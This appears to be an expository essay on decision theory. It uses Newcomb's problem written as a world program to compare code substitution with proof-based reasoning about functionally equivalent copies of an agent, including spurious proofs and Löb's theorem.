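# Functionally equivalent but differently implemented copies of an agent in its environment

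## Newcomb's problem written as a program

Decision theory is about how an agent should choose among its possible actions. In most textbook cases, the agent decides once, in one place, and the consequences follow. Other cases are harder to describe because something else in the world also arrives at the agent's decision, such as a forecaster who studied the agent yesterday or a second machine with the same software. If the agent is a computer program, that other process may be an exact copy of it, a rewritten program with the same output, a rough model of the agent, or an argument on paper about what the agent will do. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these processes count as further occurrences of the agent's decision. In particular, they disagree about whether a predictor's answer is part of what the agent decides when the predictor works it out without ever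 running the agent's code.

The usual test case comes from the physicist William Newcomb and first appeared in print in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has since gone away. The agent knows all this, and knows that her forecasts are nearly always right.

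| | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal writes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus on the right choice.

### Three theories and their verdicts

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column of the table. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by its effects, and the agent's choice today can't affect what the predictor did yesterday. CDT therefore prescribes two-boxing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, and making the predictor more accurate doesn't change this. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well.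 She would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an action as evidence and rates it by how good the news would be that one had done it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing has 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT prescribes one-boxing. For a predictor with accuracy R, the expected payoffs are R × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for two-boxing. Neal notes that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff as soon as R passes 50.05%.

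One-boxers point out that most people who leave the $1,000 behind go home with a million. Two-boxers reply that those people were lucky in the boxes they were given. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than the other passengers but did not become rich by flying business class.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output with the best consequences, supposing that whatever depends on that output changes too. FDT prescribes one-boxing, and the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor did, whereas an FDT agent reasons that the prediction and the choice depend on the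 same function. Similarly, two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336 even if their designs differ.

FDT thus needs an answer to the question about predictors, whereas an EDT agent needs only the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the predictor does not literally carry out the agent's decision function, but they treat her accurate mental representation of it as enough. It is easier to examine why that should be enough when the problem is written so that every part of the predictor is visible.

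### The world program

Slepnev's (2010) LessWrong forum post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* supplied such a form. It represents the whole situation as a short program, `world()`, that takes no inputs and returns the payoff. A program of this kind is called a world program. The agent is also a program, `agent()`, which returns 1 to take only the opaque box or 2 to take both. In the code below, `x ? a : b` means "a if x is true, otherwise b".

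| Line | What happens there |
|---|---|
| `def world():` | This names the program. The empty brackets show that it takes no inputs. |
| `box1 = 1000` | The transparent box gets $1,000. |
| `box2 = (agent() == 2) ? 0 : 1000000` | The prediction: run the agent, leave the opaque box empty if the result is 2, and otherwise put in $1,000,000. |
| `return box2 + ((agent() == 2) ? box1 : 0)` | The choice: run the agent again and pay out the opaque box, together with the transparent one if the result is 2. |

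If `agent()` returns 1, the opaque box is filled, the last line adds nothing, and the payoff is $1,000,000. If `agent()` returns 2, the opaque box stays empty and the payoff is $1,000. The other two amounts in the payoff table, $1,001,000 and $0, are impossible because the prediction and the choice are two runs of the same program. Slepnev's predictor is therefore perfect, unlike the one in Newcomb's original problem, which is only very good.

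A call site is a place where a world program calls the agent's program by name. The program for Newcomb's problem has two. Nobody can build a predictor that runs a copy of a human agent, and Neal argues that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person even in principle. If the agent is software, a predictor can duplicate the program's state, run the duplicate on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings, and read off the choice ahead of time. Neal does not regard this as the standard Newcomb problem, which concerns human choices, and leaves open whether the right decision is the same in both.

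### How a fixed program can have a choice

`agent()` is deterministic, so every run from the same starting state gives the same result. It also has no inputs, so its text alone determines that result, just as the digits alone determine the sum of 6288 and 1048. The same holds for `world()`. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, a sequel to Slepnev's post, Nesov (2010) calls these constant programs and warns against the tempting mistake of treating the two calls to `agent()` as a parameter that the agent can set. Both calls can be replaced with the full text of `agent()`, which leaves the world program with no adjustable part.

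This makes ordinary deliberation look strange, because weighing two actions means considering what would happen if one took each of them. Suppose that `agent()` returns 1. Then asking "what if it returned 2?" is like asking "what if 6288 + 1048 were 7337?", since neither is possible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. Elementary logic doesn't help to evaluate it, because it treats every "if … then" statement with a false first half as true. Both "if `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is $1,000" and "if `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is five billion dollars" are therefore true.

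Conditional probability doesn't solve the problem either. The probability of a payoff given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that this is 0/0 for an action the agent is certain not to take, and attributes the problem to the agent being part of its world. Someone playing a video game is outside the game, can press different buttons, and can treat what appears on the screen as a function of the presses. An agent inside its world has no such function to work with, because its action is one more fact about that world and it only ever takes one action.

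Nesov answers part of the puzzle by distinguishing an output that is fixed from one that is known. `agent()` usually cannot infer what it will return until it has finished, and its own computation makes "`agent()` returns 1" true or false, so deliberation still matters. But this distinction does not explain what it would mean for the program to return the other number. One proposal is code substitution, which replaces the agent's code in the world program with an action and runs the result. Slepnev's own agent instead searches for proofs about the payoff of each action.

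### Programs and functions

Either way, one has to find the agent's decision in the world, and it matters whether one looks for a program or for a function. A program is a text of instructions. A function, in the mathematical sense, is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Here are two programs, in plain words, that put a list of numbers in order:

```
quicksort(list):
    if the list has fewer than two numbers, return it
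    call the first number the pivot
    return quicksort(the others below the pivot),
           then the pivot,
           then quicksort(the rest)

mergesort(list):
    if the list has fewer than two numbers, return it
    cut the list into two halves
    mergesort each half
    return the halves merged, always taking
           the smaller of the two front numbers next
```

Quicksort and mergesort both turn the list (3, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 3), but by different steps. Quicksort picks 3 as the pivot, finds 1 and 2 below it, and sorts those two. Mergesort splits the list into (3) and (1, 2), then compares their front numbers, taking 1, then 2, then the leftover 3. Neither program contains the other's code, but they return the same result on every list of numbers, so they compute the same function. Two processes that agree on every input in a stated range are functionally equivalent over that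 range. If one of them is the agent and the other does not contain the agent's code, the other is a differently implemented copy.

An algorithm is less specific than a program's text but more specific than the function the program computes. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise relation captures when two programs express the same algorithm. For example, Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks use division. Whether these are one algorithm or two depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Sameness of function is precisely defined, but Yanofsky notes in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* that it is undecidable, so no single procedure can correctly determine for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. An agent may therefore have no way to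 tell that its environment contains a differently implemented copy of itself.

Two programs without inputs are functionally equivalent if they return the same output. If `agent()` deliberates for an hour and then returns 1, it is equivalent to a program whose only instruction is "return 1", but that program is a poor candidate for a second occurrence of the agent's decision. Anyone who counts equivalent programs as copies therefore has to specify the range of inputs or situations over which they must agree.

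### Four ways to predict an agent

A predictor who wants to know what `agent()` will return can run the agent's code, as Slepnev's world program does. She can instead run a rewritten version, made by translating `agent()` into another language or replacing its methods with faster ones, much as one might replace quicksort with mergesort. She can run a simplified model that omits most of what `agent()` does but is usually right. Or she can reason about the agent without running anything. Someone who knows that a program sorts lists can tell that it will turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 without tracing its steps, and a predictor may similarly be able to show from the agent's code that it must return 1. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for most of these methods, since their predictor may use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation.

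Neal, who defends CDT, recommends two-boxing against a predictor who relies on general facts about people, but one-boxing against a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts in detail. In the second case, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Choosing one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if it is the original. If both are equally likely, one-boxing yields $499,500 more on average through its causal effects alone, provided that the simulated agent cares what the real one receives.

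This argument works only if the predictor's machine contains someone who can wonder whether they are the agent or the simulation. A detailed simulation may contain such a person, at least on the view of consciousness that Neal assumes, but a page of reasoning presumably does not. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) tentatively suggests that an agent should identify with the prediction even when nobody simulated anything, and treat whatever is sure to act exactly as it does like an exact copy of itself. Rewritten programs and sound arguments would then be treated as copies, along with simulations. But this assumes that matching output is sufficient, and a causal decision theorist has no evident reason to accept that.

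Nesov expressed the difficulty in code by changing one name in Slepnev's program. The prediction line becomes `box2 = (agent2() == 2) ? 0 : 1000000`, where `agent2()` is a separate program that gives the same output as `agent()` but may otherwise be completely different. The payoffs are still $1,000,000 if the agent returns 1 and $1,000 if it returns 2. But the program now calls `agent()` only in the line for the choice, so code substitution applies only there.

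## The view that only the agent's own code counts

Code substitution turns the question "what if the agent acted otherwise?" into an instruction to edit a program. It has four steps:

1. Find every call site of `agent()` in the world program.
2. Write one of the possible actions there in place of the call.
3. Run the edited program and note the payoff.
4. Do the same for every other action, then choose the action with the highest payoff.

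In Slepnev's `world()`, writing 1 at both call sites gives $1,000,000 and writing 2 at both gives $1,000, so the agent returns 1.

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) contains the idea behind the procedure. If a program S returns Y rather than Z, every program that calls S receives Y, and anyone who knows those programs can trace how this changes the rest of their run. Dai calls these changes computational consequences. If another program, S′, always gives the same output as S but has different code, Dai classes the effects on programs that call S′ as logical consequences of the same choice.

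Code substitution captures the computational consequences but not the logical ones. People who hold that only the agent's own code counts accept this omission. To them, the agent's decision occurs wherever its code runs, and a program that has different code but gives the same outputs is just another part of the environment, like the $1,000 in the transparent box. In online discussions, this view was mostly a suggestion from readers who wondered why anything more complicated was needed.

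### A predictor with different code

Nesov's variant of the program, called `world2()`, shows why one might. Its prediction line calls `agent2()`, so the only call site left is the one for the choice. Code substitution puts 1 and then 2 there and leaves `agent2()` alone, so the result depends on what `agent2()` returns:

| Output of `agent2()` | Payoff with action 1 | Payoff with action 2 |
|---|---|---|
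| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $1,000 |

Action 2 pays $1,000 more in either row, so the agent takes both boxes. But `agent2()` always has the same output as the agent, so it also returns 2, the opaque box stays empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had returned 1, `agent2()` would also have returned 1, and the payoff would have been $1,000,000. The calculation went wrong by including $1,001,000 and $0, which are payoffs for cases where the two programs disagree.

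The agent can compare the columns without running `agent2()`, and it may have to. If `agent2()` is a translation of the agent into another programming language, it will also try to evaluate `world2()`, which means running `agent2()` again, and so on without end.

An obvious fix is to search for the agent's code as well as its name. If someone has pasted the full text of `agent()` into the prediction line, this search will find it, and code substitution will again recommend one box. But Nesov points out that this doesn't help with `agent2()`, whose code may look nothing like the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask whether a reasoner could still recognise its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code. A plain text search could not, since even renaming a variable would make it fail. A programmer can make the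 search ignore names and spacing, but it will still find only copies that differ in ways the programmer anticipated.

A search for the agent's own code can also miss the agent's own action. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov describes a world program that calls `agent1()` for the choice and `agent2()` for the prediction, while the agent knows its own code only as `agent3()`. All three programs have the same output. The world program never calls `agent3()`, so code substitution leaves it unchanged and every action appears to have the same payoff. But the payoff is $1,000,000 if the three programs return 1 and $1,000 if they return 2. Software that has its own source code but runs in compiled form would have a similar problem if it searched a description of its computer for that source code.

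A third version of the program, `world3(action)`, makes the original mistake look natural. It differs from `world2()` only in the last line, which uses an input labelled `action` instead of calling `agent()`. The program receives the agent's decision as that input, so the agent doesn't have to look for call sites. But `agent2()` is still in the prediction line, so `world3(2)` is again $1,000 higher than `world3(1)`. An agent that chooses by comparing these two values again ends up with $1,000, even though they seem obviously to be the payoffs of the two actions.

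Nesov calls the mistake explicit dependence bias, the tendency to give a labelled dependence more weight than an unlabelled one that matters just as much. Control problems usually supply such a label by specifying how an outcome depends on some variable, and the task is to find the variable's best value. Nesov advises removing the label by writing a program without inputs whose only instruction is `return world3(agent())`. This program becomes equivalent to `world2()` once the code of `world3()` is written out. The agent then has to work out everything that depends on its decision by reasoning about what the programs return.

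### Where code substitution works

A reader, Drahflow, asked Nesov what was wrong with listing the possible actions, running the world program with each one in place of the agent's call, and returning the best action. Nesov answered by pointing to `world2()`. Readers of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* made a similar suggestion to Slepnev. One proposed tabulating `world(1)`, `world(2)` and so on, and another asked what Slepnev's search for proofs added to this. "Admittedly, not much," Slepnev replied, except that the agent would notice an `agent2()` that provably returns the same value as `agent()`. Slepnev had wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider alternatives, and called the construction completely impractical.

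For a world program with no hidden copies, then, the simpler method works just as well, and it needs no impossible suppositions. If `agent()` returns 1, writing 2 at the call sites creates a different world program with a definite payoff, so there is no need to suppose that `agent()` itself returns 2. The method therefore avoids "if … then" statements that are true only because their first half is false, and conditional probabilities that come out as 0/0.

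It also doesn't need proofs. The reader who proposed the table conceded that proving a world program's payoff can sometimes be quicker than running the program, but expected running it to be quicker more often. Writing a number at each call site also prevents a regress. An agent that ran `world()` unedited would call itself, and that second run would call `world()` again.

Imperfect predictors cause no difficulty as long as their link to the agent is an explicit call. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In the example, the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A programmer can write this opponent as a call to `agent()` followed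 by a weighted coin toss that sometimes reverses the answer. Code substitution then gives these average payoffs:

- Cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent cooperates. If a Newcomb predictor is written in the same way, with a 1% chance of reversing the answer, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two. FDT and EDT give the same figures.

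The method assumes that the world program responds only to the number that the agent returns. Slepnev accepted the table of payoffs on that condition and said that it was no longer guaranteed if the world program inspected the agent's code or measured how long it ran. Suppose that a world program pays $1,000,000 to any agent that returns 1 within a second. Code substitution predicts the full amount for action 1, because a bare number takes no time to compute, but an agent that deliberates for an hour before returning 1 gets nothing. Other methods can fail in such worlds too. As Slepnev noted, no agent can do well in all of them, because a world program could single out any particular agent's code and penalise it.

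Some world programs fall between an explicit call and a hidden copy. In one of Dai's examples, the world program passes the agent's code to a prediction routine, and the agent has to examine that routine to judge its accuracy. If code substitution replaces the code passed to the routine with "return 2", the routine receives a one-line program. It may predict that program perfectly and still be unreliable about the real agent, whose code is much harder to analyse.

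### Who decides where the agent's name goes

A defender of code substitution can object that `world2()` is a bad description of the problem. Anyone who knows that the predictor always matches the agent should write `agent()` in the prediction line. That turns `world2()` back into `world()`, and code substitution then recommends taking one box.

But matching output alone can't justify writing the agent's name. In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), a post about Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky imagines learning from a reliable source that another player in a prisoner's dilemma will make the same choice as oneself. The other player is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the source knew the choices would match only because it had simulated both players. A modeller who wrote `agent()` for the paper would calculate a payoff of 2 for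 cooperating and 1 for defecting, and would recommend cooperating. Yudkowsky recommends defecting, because the paper would have "Defect" written on it whatever one did.

Some readers disagreed, arguing that if the source is reliable, the players will either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky's answer seems right if one already knows that the other player is a piece of paper. The modeller therefore needs a criterion that includes `agent2()` and excludes the paper, and code substitution doesn't supply one.

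Drescher, who wrote the post and the book *Good and Real*, raised a more general objection in the same discussion. He asked when two computations in the world should share a name in the world program. The answer is easy if they are the same physical state. Otherwise, they may run on different hardware, use different algorithms, and give matching answers only after their inputs and outputs are translated. Drescher saw considerable latitude in whether to call two such computations equivalent.

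To show how much this choice matters, he rewrote one of Dai's world programs, for a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In the ordinary version, the equivalent change is to make the prediction line call a fixed program, either S1, which returns 1, or S2, which returns 2. The last line still calls `agent()`. Code substitution then recommends taking both boxes, whichever fixed program the prediction line calls.

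If the agent returns 2, the version with S2 and `world()` both leave the opaque box empty and pay $1,000. They differ only in what would have happened if the agent had returned 1. `world()` would have paid $1,000,000, and the version with S2 would have paid $0. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that counterfactual, so a modeller who writes `agent()` in both places has settled the argument before the procedure starts. Drescher thought that the shared name was the correct choice, but that a decision theory has to explain why.

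Drescher had a similar worry about timeless decision theory, which changes every instance of the agent's computation together. The theory may postulate the inference "if I choose both boxes, so does the simulation" without giving a basis for it. A one-boxer has to justify that inference, since a two-boxer holds that the simulation matches the agent's actual choice but would not necessarily match a different one. Drescher expected this problem to become more important for predictors that only roughly resemble the agent.

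The modeller might answer that the world program is part of the problem, so different programs simply pose different problems. But then it has to be clear which program describes a given situation, and having the right output isn't enough. If `agent()` returns 2, `world2()` returns 1000. So does this program:

`return 1000 + 5000000 * (2 - agent())`

The added term is zero as long as the agent returns 2. Substituting 1 for the call makes the term 5,000,000, so one-boxing appears to pay $5,001,000. Anyone allowed to replace `world2()` with any equivalent program that mentions `agent()` can therefore give the untaken action whatever payoff they like. The world program has to reflect the structure of the situation as well as its outcome, including which parts of the situation are the agent.

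Other theories face this difficulty too. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a request for comments on an alternative way to evaluate actions, agrees that identifying which structures implement a given function is a deep problem, but denies that its proposal introduced the problem. An FDT agent would also have to recognise its decision function if something computed it inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Soares and Fallenstein find a related problem in CDT, which needs a model with a single item for "the agent's action". In an accurate physical description, a great many transistors or neurons produce that action, and its boundary is especially unclear if the agent runs on several machines.

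Some proposals do not address part of the difficulty. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* does not try to define when two algorithms are the same in any abstract sense. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) starts from a computable representation of the environment and recasts FDT as a search over programs. Its author finds this clearer than definitions based on counterfactuals and mathematical logic. If such a search works by inserting candidate programs into the environment, someone still has to specify where they go.

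Every theory needs some way to find the agent in the world, but this need weakens the main attraction of code substitution, which was that it is mechanical. The substitution is mechanical only after someone has put the agent's name in the right places, and that was the hard part for `world2()`.

### The comparison with causal decision theory

The mistake in `world2()` looks like ordinary causal reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein describe a standard way to make CDT precise, using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one finds the agent's action in the diagram, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets it to the chosen value and follows the effects forward. Everything that isn't an effect of the action stays the same.

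In `world()`, this means changing the call in the last line and leaving the prediction unchanged, even though the prediction is a run of the same code. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in `world()` and in `world2()`. Code substitution changes both calls in `world()` but only one in `world2()`, so it gives the same recommendation as CDT only in `world2()`.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. CDT assigns some fixed probability p to the copy cooperating. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so CDT recommends defecting whatever p is. Both copies reason this way, so each gets 1. If the program calls `agent()` for both players, code substitution compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and the agent cooperates. If the second player is a rewritten version of the agent, code substitution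 leaves its move fixed, so the agent again compares 2p with 2p + 1 and defects.

A causal decision theorist can defend taking both boxes in `world2()` because the opaque box was already empty when the agent chose, so taking only that box would have left the agent with nothing. Someone who relies on code substitution can't use this defence, because the contents of the box were also settled before the choice in `world()`, where they recommended taking only one box. In both programs, the choice doesn't cause the prediction, and a given output earns the same payoff.

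Suppose that the predictor translates her working copy of the agent into another programming language, and her forecasts remain as accurate as before. CDT's recommendation stays the same, and so does FDT's, since an FDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, imagines changes in everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure. But an agent that uses code substitution switches from one box to two and loses $999,000. It could avoid the loss if it could find out that the translated program will return the same output it does.

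## The view that provable equivalence counts

We can show that two programs agree without running either of them. Quicksort and mergesort both put a list of numbers in ascending order, and a list has only one such arrangement, so they must always return the same result. An agent that can reason like this and has the source code of itself and its world can look for a proof that `agent2()` returns whatever `agent()` returns, so nobody has to tell it where its copies are.

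Nesov built an account of control on this idea and called it ambient control. An agent has ambient control over anything, anywhere in the world, that it can infer from statements about its own decision. The agent isn't given a list of its occurrences or a variable to adjust. Nesov describes it as starting out "nowhere and everywhere", and part of its work is to find out what depends on it.

Inference can amount to control because the agent can make a statement such as "`agent()` returns 1" true, even though it normally can't derive the statement beforehand. It can therefore suppose that it returns 1, derive what follows, do the same for 2, and then make one of the two suppositions true. Everything that follows from that supposition is then true as well. If the predictor's forecast follows from it, the agent controls the forecast in the same sense as it controls the payoff.

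### The proof-searching agent

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a program that works this way:

1. It starts with the source code of `agent()` and `world()`.
2. It searches through all formal proofs up to a fixed length, in a system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.
3. It notes every theorem of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U".
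4. When the search ends, it picks the theorem with the largest U and returns the A in that theorem.

For Newcomb's problem, the search finds a payoff of $1,000,000 for action 1 and $1,000 for action 2, so the agent returns 1. Both proofs are easy, and neither requires examining the agent's own code. Soares and Fallenstein discuss proof search as one of two attempts to make sense of counterpossibles. The other is based on graphical models.

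Since the agent returns 1, "if `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is $1,000" and "if `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is five billion dollars" are both true, but the search finds only the first. If it also found the second, five billion dollars would be the largest payoff on the list, so the agent would return 2. The second statement would then be false, because `world()` pays $1,000 for action 2. So if the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, the search can't contain a proof of the second statement.

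The agent can't prove what it will return either, as Will Sawin, a reader of Nesov's post, explained. A proof that the agent returns 1 is also a proof that it doesn't return 2. A few more lines extend this to a proof that action 2 pays five billion dollars, and the agent would then return 2. So if an agent proves it will take some action and has enough room left to extend the proof, it doesn't take that action. An outside observer who understands the agent well may still be able to prove what it does.

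Another reader wondered why the agent couldn't go through this argument itself and conclude that it will return 1. The agent would need to know that its own axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms can't prove this unless they are inconsistent.

The guarantee covers only the action that the agent takes. Suppose the search finds theorems giving a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000. A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that no similar guarantee shows the agent would have got 5 by returning 1. Here, "would have got 5" has no clear meaning beyond the search having found that theorem. Nesov is content with this. He thinks a problem description should specify only the actual world, and the alternatives should come from the agent's reasoning.

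### Deriving the payoffs of `world2()`

Suppose that the agent has proved a lemma, or preliminary result, that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same number. It can then work through `world2()` once for each action:

| | Suppose `agent()` returns 1 | Suppose `agent()` returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By the lemma, `agent2()` returns | 1 | 2 |
| The opaque box contains | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The last line adds | $0 | $1,000 |
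| `world2()` returns | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent returns 1 and gets the million. The payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, which led to the wrong answer under code substitution, never come up. Nesov calls the pair of resulting implications a "moral argument". Only one of them has a true antecedent, and the agent's decision determines which.

Without the lemma, the agent can prove only that action 1 pays either $1,000,000 or $0, and that action 2 pays either $1,001,000 or $1,000. Slepnev's agent can't use either statement because neither gives a definite payoff. How hard the lemma is to prove depends on where `agent2()` came from. If someone translated `agent()` instruction by instruction, the agent can show that each translated instruction does the same as the original. If the translator also replaced quicksort with mergesort, the agent also needs the argument about ascending order.

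The agent can also handle Nesov's world program that never calls it. In that program, `agent1()` makes the choice, `agent2()` makes the prediction, and the agent knows its own code as `agent3()`. The agent now needs two lemmas, that `agent1()` matches `agent3()` and that `agent2()` matches `agent3()`, to derive the same two payoffs. It proves that the choice is its own in the same way it proves that the prediction matches.

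The agent needs to be able to prove a connection between the two programs' outputs, but the outputs don't have to be equal. *Towards a New Decision Theory* also counts effects on a program that returns only the first bit of the agent's output, or that agrees with the agent on only some inputs. Suppose that a predictor's program returns 2 when the agent returns 1, and 1 when the agent returns 2, and that she fills the opaque box when her program returns 2. An agent that can prove this relation will find the same two payoffs as before.

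### Dai's mathematical intuition module

Dai's theory, which later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), needs the same inferences but doesn't explain how to make them. For each possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" assigns a probability to every way in which the world program might run. The agent then chooses the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E is a possible run of the program, P_Y(E) is its probability if the output is Y, and U(E) is how much the agent values it. Dai left the inside of this subroutine, later called a module, unspecified because it was an open problem how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics. Even the use of expected value here was a temporary placeholder. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Ambient decision theory* describes Nesov's approach as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic instead of the module.

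Probabilities would help an agent that suspects a connection but can't prove it. Suppose the agent thinks `agent2()` will match its output with probability p, whichever number it returns. Its expected payoffs are then the same as with a predictor of accuracy p, so it should take one box if p is above 50.05%.

But it isn't enough for the module to be accurate. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world program that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The module assigns 99% probability to both "if `agent()` returns 1, the payoff is 1" and "if `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is 5", so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't return 1. The module would therefore pass a test that only penalized it for assigning high probability to false statements. Proofs seem safer, since the argument about five billion dollars shows that Slepnev's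 agent can't be misled this way.

### A program that only returns 1

Suppose the prediction line calls `one()`, a program whose only instruction is "return 1". This program has no inputs, so it is functionally equivalent to every agent that takes one box. If equal output were enough to make `one()` an occurrence of the agent's decision, a one-boxing agent would have to assume that `one()` would return 2 if the agent returned 2.

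The proof-searching agent doesn't suppose this. It can prove that `one()` returns 1 by running it. To prove that `agent()` matches `one()`, it would have to prove that it returns 1 itself, which it can't do while it is still deciding. It therefore finds a payoff of $1,000,000 for action 1 and $1,001,000 for action 2, so it chooses action 2 and takes both boxes, and its output differs from that of `one()`.

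This result seems right, because nothing about the agent went into `one()`, so the opaque box would have been full whatever the agent did. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The agent can prove that the paper defects, compare a payoff of 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and defect. Provability supplies a criterion, which code substitution lacked, that includes `agent2()` and excludes the paper.

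In Yudkowsky's example, however, a reliable source has also told the agent that the two choices will match. If the agent adds this to its axioms and can read the paper, it can prove its own action and can no longer reason reliably about the other one. If it can't read the paper, it finds a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates and the source turns out to be wrong. The source could truthfully say the choices will match only to an agent that would defect on hearing it. The agent is safer if it accepts a match only when it can derive one from the two programs' code.

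The case for excluding `one()` is less clear if it is the result of a prediction. Suppose that the predictor examined the agent's code yesterday, proved that it would take one box, and left behind a machine that runs `one()`. If she had proved the opposite, the machine would now return 2. A world program that starts today omits her examination, so the agent finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A competent predictor would have foreseen that and left a machine that returns 2, in which case the agent gets $1,000. A world program that starts yesterday includes the examination, and the agent may be able to prove how the result depends on its own output. Excluding `one()` is therefore right as long as the world program starts early enough to include whatever determined the function's contents.

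The word "provable" also raises a technical problem. Any program that halts has a proof of its output, namely a record of every step of the run. So if `agent()` returns 1, Peano arithmetic contains a proof that `agent()` and `one()` have the same output, though it may be far too long for the agent to find. For programs that halt and have no inputs, provable equivalence without a limit on proof length is the same as equal output. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, accepts that the agent's decision is provable in the agent's own system, and says that the best one can hope for is that the agent doesn't find the proof before it decides. The view therefore has to be that a process counts if the agent can prove the connection before it decides.

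### Copies that are cheap to run

A proof that records a program's run is roughly as long as the run itself, which normally stops the agent from proving its own action this way. A faster copy could provide a shortcut. Suppose that `agent2()` is an optimised translation that finishes in a thousandth of the time. The agent could then reason as follows:

1. `agent2()` returns 1, as a run of it shows.
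2. `agent()` returns the same number as `agent2()`, by the lemma.
3. Therefore `agent()` returns 1 and doesn't return 2.
4. Therefore, if `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is five billion dollars.

The last line is a valid conclusion, and it would still be valid with any other amount. Such a proof is called spurious because it relies only on the fact that the agent doesn't take the action.

Dai noticed that an agent can run into something like this by accident. In a 2011 note, later included in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, two UDT agents play a prisoner's dilemma. One has 10^100 steps to decide and the other has vastly more. While working out the consequences of cooperating and defecting, the second agent is likely to come across a proof by simulation. Dai called this the problem of unintentional simulation.

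Slepnev's agent has some protection. If its search covered all four lines, it would return 2 to get the five billion dollars, and the third line would be false. So if the axioms are sound, either `agent2()` isn't that fast or the lemma isn't that easy to prove. This protection depends on the agent examining every proof up to its limit and acting on the largest payoff.

An agent that acts on the first theorem it finds about each action has no such protection. In Nesov's example, an agent facing `world()` first finds "if `agent()` returns 1, the payoff is 0" and "if `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is $1,000", so it returns 2. Both theorems are then true and the logic is sound, but the agent gets $999,000 less than it could have.

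Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) works out a complete case, based on a problem that Fallenstein was the first to point out. The world program pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. A separate program searches for a proof and passes it to the agent. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The search program looks only for a proof of this statement, called X:

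*If the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5.*

Suppose X has a proof. The search program will find it and the agent will take action 1. The payoff will be 5, which makes the first half of X true, and the second half will be true because the agent took action 1. So if X is provable, X is true, and the formal system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system of this kind that proves "if X is provable, then X" also proves X. So X does have a proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

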